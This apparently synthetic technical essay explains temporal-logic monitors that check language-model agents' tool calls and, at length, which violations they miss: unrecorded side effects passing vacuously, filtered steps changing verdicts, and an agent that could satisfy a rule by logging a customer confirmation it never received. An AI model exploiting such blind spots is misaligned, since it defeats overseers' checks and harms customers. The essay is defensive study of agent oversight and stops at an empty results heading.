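# Temporal-logic monitors over the tool calls of language-model agents, and what they miss

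## Agents, tool calls and temporal logic: the background

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like look up a customer, send an email or refund a card payment. Companies that use such agents often have written rules about the order of these actions, for instance that a support agent must authenticate a customer before opening an order. Since 2024 a number of researchers have proposed writing such rules as formulas of temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about what comes before and after what, and checking the agent's tool calls against them with a small program called a monitor. Computer scientists have built monitors for conventional software for more than twenty years, in a field called runtime verification, and much of the theory applies unchanged to agents.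 The input is different, because a monitor for an agent works on a record of tool calls that contains only what its designers chose to include.

### From a proposed call to a trace

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, the application's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same loop, in which the application sends the model a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code on its own side and returns the output. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an identifier that later pairs it with its result, the tool's name, and an input object with the arguments.

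A monitor inside the developer's application can hold back a tool call after the request arrives and before the tool runs, but only if the tool runs in that application. Anthropic calls these client tools and distinguishes them from server tools, such as web search, which run on the provider's side. The monitor has no similar chance to intervene before a server tool runs.

For example, a shop's support agent might have three tools: `approve` marks an order as cleared for a refund, `refund` pays the money back, and `confirm` sends the customer a confirmation. In one session, the agent approves order 1182, refunds $50 on it and sends the confirmation. The trace is the ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results.

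Temporal formulas use atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one step of the trace, rather than raw calls. Three are enough for the shop. The proposition *approve* is true at a step where the agent calls `approve`, and *refund* and *confirm* work the same way. Together they form the event alphabet, the fixed vocabulary for the monitor's formulas. Labelling turns a raw event into truth values for these propositions. The call "refund $50 on order 1182" becomes *refund* true, *approve* false, *confirm* false, which leaves out the order number and the amount.

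To restrict the amount of a refund, the designer has to add a proposition for it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give an example with a refund limit of $42. The agent proposes a refund of $50 after approval, and the monitor blocks the call because the proposition "the amount is at most 42" is false. Unless the labelling also reads tool results, the proposition *approve* is true even if the shop's `approve` tool returns "denied", because the agent did call the tool. Xiao and colleagues' system adds each result to the record of the call that produced it and does not count it as a separate step, so "the next step" always means the agent's next action.

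### Six operators and two rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) was originally used to describe infinite runs, and its variant LTLf uses the same syntax to describe finite ones. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) prefer LTLf for business processes because each instance of a process should eventually end, as should a customer-service session. The first five operators below look forward from the current step, and the sixth looks back. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formula.

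| Operator | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step of the trace |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| X φ | next | there is a next step, and φ holds there |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | as U, but also true if ψ never comes and φ holds to the end |
| P φ | once | φ holds now or held at some earlier step |

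The rule "no refund before approval" is an example of precedence. It has two equivalent forms, one looking forward and one looking back:

¬refund W approve

G(refund → P approve)

The formula uses weak until because U would also require an approval in every session, including those in which nobody asks for a refund. The formula abbreviates (¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund, and the second half is easy to get wrong. De Giacomo and colleagues discuss a booking process in which a customer may collect a ticket only after paying, and print the rule as (¬get U pay) ∨ ¬F pay. The last term should be ¬F get, because the printed formula holds on a trace where the customer collects the ticket and never pays.

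"Every refund is later confirmed" is a response rule:

G(refund → F confirm)

The automaton shows why the two rules behave very differently when monitored, even though they look symmetric, with one referring to the past and the other to the future.

### Turning a formula into an automaton

One way to build the automaton is to split a formula into what must hold at the current step and what must hold from the next step onwards. For precedence the split is

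¬refund W approve = approve ∨ (¬refund ∧ N(¬refund W approve))

where N is the weak next operator, "at the next step, if there is one". The ordinary X would be wrong, because it is false at the last step of a trace.

Each event lets us simplify the formula. If the event is *approve*, the left half is true, so the whole formula is true and nothing remains to check. If the event is *refund*, both halves are false, so the formula is false. If the event is *confirm* or any call outside the vocabulary, the left half is false and the right half reduces to the original formula. The only formulas that can remain are therefore the original, "true" and "false". These are the three states of the automaton, which we can call *waiting*, *cleared* and *violated*. Once the automaton enters *cleared* or *violated*, it stays there. A session complies if it ends in *waiting* or *cleared*.

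The automaton for the response rule needs two states, *nothing owed* and *confirmation owed*. In *nothing owed*, only the original formula remains. A refund adds the obligation F confirm and moves the automaton to *confirmation owed*, and a confirmation moves it back. A session complies if it ends in *nothing owed*.

The shop's three-event trace takes the two automata through the following states.

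| Event | No refund before approval | Every refund later confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | waiting: still open | nothing owed: still open |
| approve | cleared: permanently true | nothing owed: still open |
| refund | cleared: permanently true | confirmation owed: still open |
| confirm | cleared: permanently true | nothing owed: still open |

If the agent had called `refund` first, the precedence automaton would have moved immediately to *violated* and stayed there, even if an approval had followed.

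In runtime verification, this rewriting technique is called formula progression. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) formalise it in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and prove it sound and complete up to finite traces. Xiao and colleagues use it because the monitor needs to store only the remaining formula, and the work per event does not grow with the length of the session. Their monitor reports a violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", so incomplete simplification can delay the report beyond the first step at which the violation was certain.

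### Verdicts on a session that has not ended

While a session is running, the monitor has only the beginning of a trace, so it needs three verdicts. A formula is permanently true if every possible continuation satisfies it, permanently false if none does, and otherwise still open. In the automaton, the verdict depends on which states remain reachable. A session that enters *cleared* or *violated* cannot leave it, so the formula is permanently true in the first state and permanently false in the second. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that a definite verdict never changes, so the monitor can stop checking a rule once it reaches one.

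De Giacomo and colleagues divide the open verdict into temporarily true and temporarily false. The shop's response rule is temporarily false after the refund and temporarily true after the confirmation. The distinction shows whether the rule would hold if the session stopped at that moment, not whether it can still be satisfied or broken later.

Precedence is a safety property. In the definition that Bollig uses, this means that every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In the shop example, that beginning ends with the premature refund. The response rule has no such point, because any unfinished session can still be extended to satisfy the rule, by appending a confirmation, or to break it, by appending a refund and stopping there. Only the end of the session settles the verdict. Under the older logic of infinite runs, a monitor could never reach a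 verdict on this rule, which is a good practical argument for LTLf.

A monitor can block the premature refund, but it cannot enforce a response rule in the same way, because blocking a call does not make the agent send a confirmation. Xiao and colleagues therefore remind the agent of each pending obligation at the end of the session, and record a failure if the agent does not act on it. They also support a stricter kind of rule, which for the shop would be G(refund → X confirm). Under this rule the agent's next call after a refund must be the confirmation, and the monitor can reject anything else. However, the formula also forbids conduct that the written rule allows, such as looking up the customer's email address in between, and an agent that stops after the refund still leaves the obligation unmet.

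A set of rules can also become impossible to satisfy together before any single rule is permanently violated. In the booking process of De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, and no booking may contain both a ticket and a cancellation. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels before getting a ticket. Each rule, taken separately, could still be satisfied or violated. But no continuation can satisfy both, so a monitor for the conjunction of the rules reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels.

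### Blocking calls and replaying records

The same automaton can be used for gating or replay. In gating, the monitor evaluates a proposed call before it runs, and the application allows or blocks the call according to the verdict. In replay, the monitor checks recorded traces without rerunning the agent. For safety rules, both methods give the same result on whether a given trace contains a violation. Replay has an advantage for response rules because the trace is complete, so the final verdict is available.

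A gate has to decide from the proposed arguments and the history, because the call has not yet produced a result. Checking the result afterwards can keep it from the agent but, as Xiao and colleagues note, does not undo the call's effects. Replay can use results freely, but it cannot show how the agent would have reacted to a block. A live agent receives an error message and may ask for the missing approval, give up, or try another route to the same end, and the record contains none of this. Replay therefore gives evidence about detection, and only indirectly about what gating would achieve.

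### Which order, and how long ago

The automata above do not distinguish one order from another. Suppose the agent approves order 1182 and then refunds order 2207. The labelling produces *approve* followed by *refund*, the automaton is in *cleared*, and the monitor reports no violation. After the first approval, every later refund in the session passes, whichever order it is for. The response rule has the same weakness, since one confirmation satisfies it for any number of refunds.

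The logic used so far is propositional: its atoms are plain yes-or-no facts. First-order temporal logic adds variables, so that a rule can refer to the same order at two moments:

∀x G(refund(x) → P approve(x))

Three states are no longer enough to monitor this formula. The monitor has to keep a list of the approved orders, which may grow during the session. In one intermediate solution, Xiao and colleagues let the monitor store an argument value and compare later arguments with it. This keeps the formula propositional and may be enough when a session concerns a single order.

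Time limits require a further extension. "Refund only within 24 hours of approval" is a statement about the clock, while X, F and P only count steps. Metric temporal logics attach an interval to the operators, and metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines intervals with variables:

∀x G(refund(x) → P≤24h approve(x))

The trace then has to contain timestamps. Bollig represents each event as a pair consisting of the set of true propositions and the time at which they held. If the log has no times, or the labelling discards the order number, no logic can recover them.

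### From software to robots to tools

Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977. It was usually applied in model checking, where a verifier examines all possible runs of a system model in advance. Runtime verification checks only the run that is taking place, so it can deal with systems for which nobody has a reliable model. This makes it attractive for language models, whose behavior is especially hard to model reliably. Bollig credits Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart with systematically developing the runtime verification framework, and credits the two of them and Andreas Bauer with the three-valued verdicts.

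An early application to language-model agents concerned robots. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had a language model translate English constraints into LTL over a predefined vocabulary of objects, places and relations. A person who knew the logic then verified each formula. At run time an automaton rejected unsafe actions, and the agent received an explanation and planned again. One of their examples is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", which becomes

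¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

The translation replaces "fish" and "fridge" with the nearest entries in the vocabulary, "salmon" and "freezer". It also uses the strong until, so it requires the salmon to reach the freezer at some point, which the English sentence arguably does not.

In the version published at a robotics conference in May 2024, Yang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five constraints at a time. With formulas a person had verified, the agent followed the constraints in every run, in both the navigation and object-handling settings. Without the human check, it followed them in 84% and 94% of runs respectively, and task success also fell, from 98% in both settings to 76% and 88%, because of mistranslated constraints. An agent given the constraints only in its prompt followed them in 56% of runs in each setting.

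The 100% result is impressive, but it depends on perfect truth-value functions for the propositions, which Yang and colleagues say they assume. In the household experiments, the simulator supplied the locations and states of objects, so the monitor could check directly whether the salmon was in the freezer. A shop's support agent has no simulator, so whoever installs the monitor has to build the labelling from the names, arguments and results of the calls.

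## Formal analysis: runs that a monitor cannot tell apart

A monitor computes its verdict only from the labelled trace, so it gives the same verdict to any two runs that produce the same labelled trace, even if one run followed the written rule and the other broke it. This holds for every formula, and a designer can use it to find a monitor's blind spots before running any agent.

### Same labels, same verdict

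Let L(τ) be the labelled trace of a run τ. If L(τ) = L(τ′) for two runs τ and τ′, then every formula over the event alphabet has the same truth value on both.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. The label of a step determines which atomic propositions are true there, and the two runs have the same label at every step. The truth value of ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ at a step depends only on the truth values of φ and ψ at that step, and the truth value of X φ, φ U ψ or P φ depends only on their truth values along the trace. Every formula therefore has the same truth value at each step of both runs. The result also covers unfinished sessions, because the verdict then depends on the possible continuations of the labelled trace, which are the same for both runs.

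Almost all of this also applies to monitors that don't use temporal logic. Any deterministic program that reads only L(τ) gives the same output for any two runs with the same L(τ), so a hand-written script or a trained classifier would have the same limit if it read the same record.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give a version for agents. They describe a run as a history H, which contains everything that happens: observations, decisions, tool calls, results, approvals, state changes and external effects. An enforcement mechanism M observes only a projection of it, written π_M(H). Two histories are indistinguishable to M when their projections are equal:

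H ≡_M H′ if and only if π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

If H breaks the rules and H′ does not, M cannot reliably decide whether to let the side effect through. Chen and colleagues use this definition to compare existing safeguards, then propose a system that holds back effects until it can check the whole task. Prompt filters read text, tool-call gates read individual requests, and output filters read the outgoing message, so each has different pairs of runs that it cannot tell apart.

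Every abstraction omits something, but a monitor can still be exact if what it omits never changes the correct answer. Ferrando (2026) proves this converse in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. Let b(τ) be the correct answer for each run τ that can occur in a given deployment. An exact monitor exists if and only if runs with equal observations always have equal correct answers. We have already seen why the condition is necessary. It is sufficient because we can define the monitor's answer on a labelled trace as b(τ) for any run τ that produces that trace, and the condition guarantees that all such runs have the same correct answer.

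An omission is therefore harmless unless it merges two runs that need different answers. The amount of a refund does not affect whether a run satisfies "no refund before approval", so the labelling can discard it. In Ferrando's example of an approval backed by a credential, the monitor does not need the credential if a trusted component checks it and passes on a yes or no. The theorem concerns only information and does not give a method for building the monitor.

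### Runs A, B and C

Consider three sessions of the shop's support agent. In run A, the agent approves order 1 and refunds it. In run B, it approves order 1 but refunds order 2. Run C has the same calls as run A, but the shop's `refund` tool also sends the customer's address to an outside company.

| Run | Labels with *approve* and *refund* | Labels with a variable for the order |
|---|---|---|
| A | approve, refund | approve(1), refund(1) |
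| B | approve, refund | approve(1), refund(2) |
| C | approve, refund | approve(1), refund(1) |

With the two plain propositions, all three runs have the same labelled trace, so the monitor passes run B as well as run A.

Adding a variable for the order distinguishes the two runs, because the first-order version of the rule is true on run A and false on run B. If a shop's software opens a new session for every order, run B is impossible and the plain propositions are enough. If a session can cover several orders, the designer needs either an order number in the labels or a separate monitor for each order, as Ferrando suggests for agents with several tasks.

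The variable does not help the monitor distinguish run C from run A. Suppose that the shop also has a rule against disclosing addresses without consent. The agent makes the same calls with the same arguments in both runs, and the tool returns the same word, "refunded". The designer can add a proposition *disclosed* to the alphabet, but the labelling has no data from which to compute it. In run B, the raw call contained the missing fact and the labelling discarded it, whereas in run C the fact was never recorded. The gap in run C is therefore in the instrumentation, and closing it requires someone to change the `refund` tool or watch its network traffic. *Kairos* (2026) likewise criticises monitors at the tool-dispatch layer for covering only the actions that an agent declares, and proposes monitoring at the system boundary instead.

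Sometimes a monitor can infer an event that it does not observe. Bollig compares two systems in which an error is invisible. In one, a visible signal *r* follows every error and never appears otherwise, so an observer who sees *r* can conclude that an error occurred. In the other, runs with and without an error look identical forever. The shop would resemble the first system if every disclosure triggered an automatic notice to the customer and the trace recorded those notices. But the inference requires knowing reliably which runs the system can produce, and a developer who connects an agent to someone else's tool may not know this.

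The same condition is an assumption in proofs that a gate prevents harm. Ferrando assumes that every effect passes through an installed decision point, that decisions and effects happen one at a time, that the gate rejects every unsafe candidate, and that a rejection stops the effect. Safety then follows by induction, because the initial empty sequence of effects is safe, a blocked request leaves the sequence unchanged, and an allowed request extends a safe sequence to another safe one. Run C violates the first assumption because the disclosure never reaches the gate as a separate effect.

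*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar theorem without assuming anything about the language model's behavior. The theorem does rely on assumptions about mediation, meaning that the monitor intercepts every relevant effect, and about how events are extracted from what it intercepts. I would not treat such a theorem as evidence that a particular agent is safe, since the difficult empirical questions are about whether those assumptions hold.

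### Passing by mistake and firing by mistake

A monitor that cannot distinguish A from C gives both the same verdict, so it either raises a false alarm on A or misses the disclosure in C. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) states as a lemma that no monitor restricted to a projection can be both sound and complete if that projection merges two states that differ in the property of interest.

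Which error occurs depends on where the missing event stands in the formula. Take the rule that every disclosure needs earlier consent:

G(disclosed → P consent)

In run C, the disclosure is unseen, so *disclosed* is false at every step of the labelled trace and the implication is true at every step. The whole formula is therefore vacuously satisfied, meaning that it holds because the left side of the implication is never true. The verdict is the same as for a session with no disclosure.

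Unseen consent has the opposite effect. If a customer agrees to a disclosure by telephone and the trace contains only tool calls, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. The shop's refund rule also produces a false violation when a manager approves a refund in a system that the monitor does not read. This is a practical problem with recorded agent runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that public benchmarks rarely record approvals, so a rule that requires approval in effect flags risky actions whether or not someone approved them.

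Both errors come from the same source in the standard semantics. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that ordinary monitors treat a proposition as false when it is absent from the trace. They use the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste with a camera and a radiation sensor. In one five-step trace, the rover inspects the first barrel, reaches the second, turns back to base, and later gives a warning. Neither radiation nor a cut in a barrel appears in the trace.

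The standard monitor reports a violation of the rule "without gamma radiation, do not abort the mission", because the rover turned back and the trace records no radiation. If the sensor missed the radiation, the rover was right to turn back. A second rule requires the rover, at some point, to find no cut in a barrel and move on to the next. The monitor reports this rule as satisfied, but that verdict has no basis if the camera missed a cut in the first barrel. A third rule states that the rover never detects gamma radiation at a barrel. The trace records no radiation, so the monitor finds no violation, and if the run ended there, LTLf would count the rule as satisfied.

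Wrongful passing is the harder of the two errors to notice. A customer whose refund the monitor blocks will complain, and somebody can then discover the missing approval, but a vacuous pass looks like good behavior. One easy precaution is to count how often the left side of each rule was true. If the count for a disclosure rule is zero after a thousand sessions, the shop has learned nothing about disclosures from that rule.

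The wording of the left side also matters. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton captures the rule only if its *Send* predicate is true for every way of sending a message, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an agent, a calendar invitation or a comment on a shared document can carry the same text as an email. If the labelling recognizes only the email tool, the other two pass vacuously.

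### Answering "unknown"

A monitor can treat missing information as unknown rather than false. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) represents a log as a partial structure, in which each atom is true, false or unknown. An atom can be unknown because it concerns an event that has not happened yet or a past state missing from the log, or because it is subjective and no system log can show whether it is true.

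Suppose the shop's log has a gap between 10:00 and 10:05. At 10:10 the agent refunds order 2, with no approval in the log. A monitor with two truth values reports a violation. In a monitor with three, *approve(2)* is unknown during the gap, so both P approve(2) and the rule are unknown at 10:10. If the refund had happened at 9:50, with a complete log up to then, the rule would have been false. If the log had recorded an approval at 9:30, the rule would have been true at 10:10 whatever happened in the gap. The third value therefore affects the result only when the missing entries could change it.

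*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) extends this approach to rules with data. It uses a real-time logic that can refer to data values, and it handles messages that arrive late or not at all. Related work on compliance also handles logs that disagree about whether an action took place. Ferrando and Malvone stay closer to ordinary LTL and split each proposition into two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". A step at which a sensor failed can then contain neither.

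Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace the single "unknown" with degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each atom, which add up to 1. The uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), where r and s are the numbers of observations for and against the atom, and 2 is their usual weight for the prior. Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence. After eight favorable observations and none against, it falls to 0.2 and belief is 0.8. This suits a camera that sees the same obstacle repeatedly. It seems less useful for a missing approval, because there is usually only one entry to find, so evidence doesn't accumulate.

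A gate must still allow or block a call when the verdict is "unknown". Allowing it may permit a violation. Blocking it may stop a legitimate refund and, as Ferrando notes, does not recover the lost distinction. The monitor can also return "unknown" only if somebody has declared what is missing. The original alphabet has no atom for disclosure, so in run C nothing is marked unknown and the monitor reports that its rules hold. The designer could add *disclosed* and mark it unknown at every refund. The monitor would then return "unknown" for every refund without recorded consent. This would reflect the missing information better than a pass, but runs A and C would still receive the same verdict.

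### Which steps the labelling can drop

Many calls make none of the propositions true. For example, when the agent looks up an email address or reads a help page, the labelled trace contains a blank step. Deleting such steps would save work.

Deleting blank steps is harmless for "no refund before approval". At each refund, P approve depends only on whether an approval came earlier, and the deletion keeps every approval and refund in the same order. More generally, Schneider shows that a filter may withhold an event from the automaton if the event would not change the automaton's state. A blank step never changes the state of the precedence automaton. Schneider also warns that an attacker who can corrupt the filter can defeat the monitor.

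The stricter rule G(refund → X confirm) fails this criterion. Suppose the agent refunds an order, looks up the customer's email address and then sends the confirmation. The full trace violates the rule, but if the labelling deletes the lookup, the confirmation comes immediately after the refund and the shortened trace satisfies the rule.

Windows that count steps change in the same way. Ferrando considers a limit of six observations, which the monitor counts after the filter has removed events. If an agent obtains approval, makes eight diagnostic calls and then acts, the approval is too old on the full trace but still fresh on the filtered one. Windows in clock time are more robust if the remaining events keep their timestamps. The 24-hour limit on an approval gives the same verdict with or without the blank steps. But a monitor that learns the time only from events may report a missed deadline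 late, because the filter has removed the step that would have shown the deadline had passed.

Blank steps can also carry information. In another of Bollig's systems, *p* appears at every step of a normal run but is absent at a step where an error occurs. The observer cannot see the error but can infer it from the blank step among the *p*s. If a filter removes the blank step, the faulty run looks normal.

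### "Refund this order and change nothing else"

Some written rules concern everything the agent was not asked to do. "Refund this order and change nothing else" is a natural instruction but very hard to express in a fixed alphabet. The designer needs a separate proposition for every change that any tool could make, such as a changed address, a cancelled subscription or a deleted note.

This resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in their 1969 essay *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program to prove that a person could phone somebody by looking up the number and dialling it. The proof needed an extra premise, that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They observed that n actions and m changeable facts might require n × m such statements about what stays the same.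 For a shop with 20 tools and 50 facts, this would be 1,000 statements.

Daniel Dennett made the problem famous among philosophers in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. In his story, a robot has to remove a wagon from a room that contains a bomb. It starts deducing the consequences of its plan, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls. Dennett asked how a reasoner can ignore irrelevant consequences without first considering each one.

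AI researchers later found workable solutions for many planning problems. Raymond Reiter's, from 1991, gives each fact a single axiom that lists all the actions that can change it, and the program assumes that the fact otherwise persists. This assumption is sensible for planning, but a monitor cannot make it, because doing so would presuppose the answer to the question the monitor is supposed to settle. The description of `refund` in run C does not mention addresses, so a program that relied on it would conclude that the call did not send the address anywhere.

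First-order logic shortens the rule considerably. If *changed(y)* means that record y changed during the step, we can write

∀x ∀y G(refund(x) ∧ changed(y) → y = x)

The formula is short, but the labelling still has to determine *changed(y)* for every record. Comparing snapshots of the shop's database before and after the call would do this for everything inside the database. The literal rule is too strict, though, because a normal refund alters the ledger and the customer's balance, so the designer has to list the permitted changes. The comparison would also miss run C, because sending an address to another company changes no record.

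### What blocking can enforce

Schneider identified a limit that would remain even if the designer had solved all of these problems and the trace recorded everything relevant. He asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching the steps of a run and terminating the run when it is about to break a policy.

His answer follows from three features of such mechanisms. They evaluate one run at a time, so the policy must be a condition on individual runs. They have no access to future steps, and a run may stop at any point, so they must reject a bad beginning even if later steps could have repaired it. They reject a run after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must have a finite beginning that is already forbidden. Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so these mechanisms cannot enforce a response rule such as "every refund is later confirmed", no matter how many propositions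 the designer adds.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Confirm within one hour of the refund" is a safety property, because once an hour has passed without a confirmation, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A monitor cannot enforce it, because the hour runs out even if the monitor stops the agent. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, and notes that a limit in execution steps would be enforceable. If the shop required a confirmation within ten calls, a gate could refuse any tenth call other than the confirmation. An agent that stopped after nine calls would still comply, even if it had never sent the confirmation.

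Later researchers relaxed these restrictions by letting monitors insert or suppress actions. A shop's monitor could then send the missing confirmation itself, which makes some response rules enforceable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) draws on this literature, which includes models of the results that actions return, to develop a theory of runtime safety for tool-using agents. These extensions give a monitor more ways to intervene but add nothing to what it reads, so it still cannot tell run A from run C.

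### Rules about sets of runs

Some policies also cannot be checked from a single run, even with a perfect record of it, because whether they are violated depends on what the agent writes in other runs. Suppose the shop keeps a secret fraud flag on some customers, and the agent must not reveal it. The agent emails a flagged customer that the refund will take five days. This email discloses the flag if the agent tells customers without a flag that refunds take two days, but reveals nothing if it tells everyone five days.

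*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such policies. A trace property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. A limit on average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

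Their main example is information flow. For a deterministic system with the set of runs T, the classic policy of noninterference requires that

for every t in T there is a t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events as t

In other words, removing the secret inputs must not change what the public can observe. Language-model agents usually vary from run to run, so a generalised version for nondeterministic systems fits them better. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. In the shop, any email the agent writes to an unflagged customer must also be possible for a flagged one. This requirement is still fairly weak because it ignores how often each email is written. An agent that writes "five days" to 99% of flagged customers and 1% of the others could satisfy it and still leak a great deal.

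Ordinary temporal logic cannot express these policies because its formulas refer to one run at a time. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) proposed logics with explicit quantifiers over several runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the algorithms for checking and monitoring them. A natural test for the shop would be to run the agent many times, changing only the fraud flag, and compare the emails. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the theory to the purpose of an agent's actions. It treats purpose as a question of information flow and concludes that guardrails cannot enforce it because they are execution monitors.

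Blocking can even create a leak. Removing runs from a system never breaks a safety property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break an information-flow policy. Suppose the agent writes "two days" or "five days" at random, regardless of the flag, and a gate blocks the two-day email for flagged customers, perhaps to leave time for a review. A customer who reads "two days" can then infer that they are not flagged.

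A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule about single runs. "Send no email after reading the fraud flag" is a safety property, and if the agent has no other access to the flag and no other way to reach the customer, the flag cannot influence what the customer sees. Schneider observes that execution monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy of this kind, which implies the absence of information flow but is not equivalent to it. Under this rule, the agent can no longer email any customer after the check, flagged or not, even to send the refund confirmation that another of the shop's rules requires.

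## Live tests of blocking: Agent-C and ContrAgent

In a live test, the monitor blocks calls while the agent is running, so the agent can respond to the block. Researchers have published detailed live tests of two systems with temporal rules, Agent-C (December 2025) and ContrAgent (September 2026). Both score close to 100% on safety. How much these scores show about safety depends on what each monitor can read and how the researchers decided which runs were safe.

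### What Agent-C records

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an event in Agent-C's trace as the tool's name, its arguments, some facts about the tools' stored data just before the call, and the tool's output. Agent-C gets the facts about stored data by running small read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. One returns the owner of an order, and another checks whether a refund would go to the original payment method.

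The event does not include the customer's messages or the state after the call. It also has no timestamp, so the language cannot directly express "within 24 hours".

Agent-C's rules use five predicates. Forall and Exists put a condition on single calls, while Before, After and Seq relate two calls. Before takes a tool P, a condition φ₁ on the call to P, an earlier tool P′, and a condition φ₂ that links the two calls. In first-order logic it becomes

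∀t [tool(t) = P ∧ φ₁ → ∃t′ < t (tool(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂)]

The condition φ₂ can use the arguments of both calls, the output of the earlier call, and the stored data just before the later one. After reverses the order, with t′ > t, and can refer only to arguments, because later outputs and states do not exist yet. The shop's approval rule would be

Before(refund(order = x), True, approve(order = y), x = y)

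This rule catches run B, in which the agent approves order 1 and refunds order 2. The language has no next operator, so it cannot express the stricter rule that the confirmation must immediately follow the refund.

### Who owns the order?

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Its retail policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. For opening an order, their rule with identification by email is, with shortened names,

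Before(get_order_details(order), True, find_user_by_email(email), output ≠ "user not found" ∧ owner(order) = output ∧ exists(order))

Here *output* is the customer identifier that the email lookup returned, and *owner* and *exists* query the shop's data. The agent must have identified a customer, and that customer must own the order.

One of the adversarial tests shows why the ownership query matters. The simulated customer correctly identifies herself as Sophia Hernandez and asks to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order, claiming that both accounts are hers.

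| Customer identified so far | Order requested | Call history alone | With the ownership query |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Sophia's | block | block |
| Sophia | Sophia's | allow | allow |
| Sophia | Ethan's | allow | block |

When the agent asks to open the order, the call history contains Sophia's identifier and the order number, but not the order's owner. An agent running under AgentSpec, a baseline, identified Sophia and then tried to open Ethan's order. Agent-C rejected the same request, and the agent passed the case to a human.

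The state query therefore distinguishes two runs that look the same in the call history. The answer comes from the shop's database, so a persuasive customer cannot change it. But somebody has to write the query, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. Agent-C also would not detect run C, in which the refund tool sends the customer's address to an outside company, because it queries the data before the call.

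Agent-C has weaker evidence about confirmations. The policy requires the customer's explicit agreement before certain changes, but the events don't include the customer's messages. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that the agent calls to record the agreement. Their cancellation rule checks for an earlier call to this tool with the right action and order number. It doesn't check what the customer wrote, so an agent can satisfy the rule by recording a confirmation it never received.

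### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C does not build an automaton. It translates its rules and the trace so far into first-order logic, adds the proposed call, and gives the result to Z3, an automated solver. If τ is the trace, c the proposed call and Ψ the rules, Agent-C allows the call when

⟦τ followed by c⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable

Agent-C allows a call only if at least one way of continuing the session would satisfy all the rules. It therefore blocks any call that would make the rules permanently false, which is also when an exact automaton would report a violation. Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can also detect conflicts between them. In the earlier booking example, it would reject a cancellation after payment, although neither rule is yet permanently false on its own.

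Agent-C runs this check while the model is writing the call. With an open-weight model, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C queries the stored data and runs the solver.
3. If the solver finds no compliant continuation, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and lets the model try again.
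4. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message in place of a call, which the model sees at its next attempt.

Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities that step 3 needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts again. In both versions, a call passes only if the solver returns "satisfiable". Agent-C therefore also rejects a call when the solver times out, after a limit that Kamath and colleagues set at two minutes.

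When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the trace can end there. If a rule still requires a later call, the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally complies with the rules, but the theorem does not cover sessions that end in error. This limit fits Schneider's result that blocking alone cannot enforce response rules.

### Results on τ-bench

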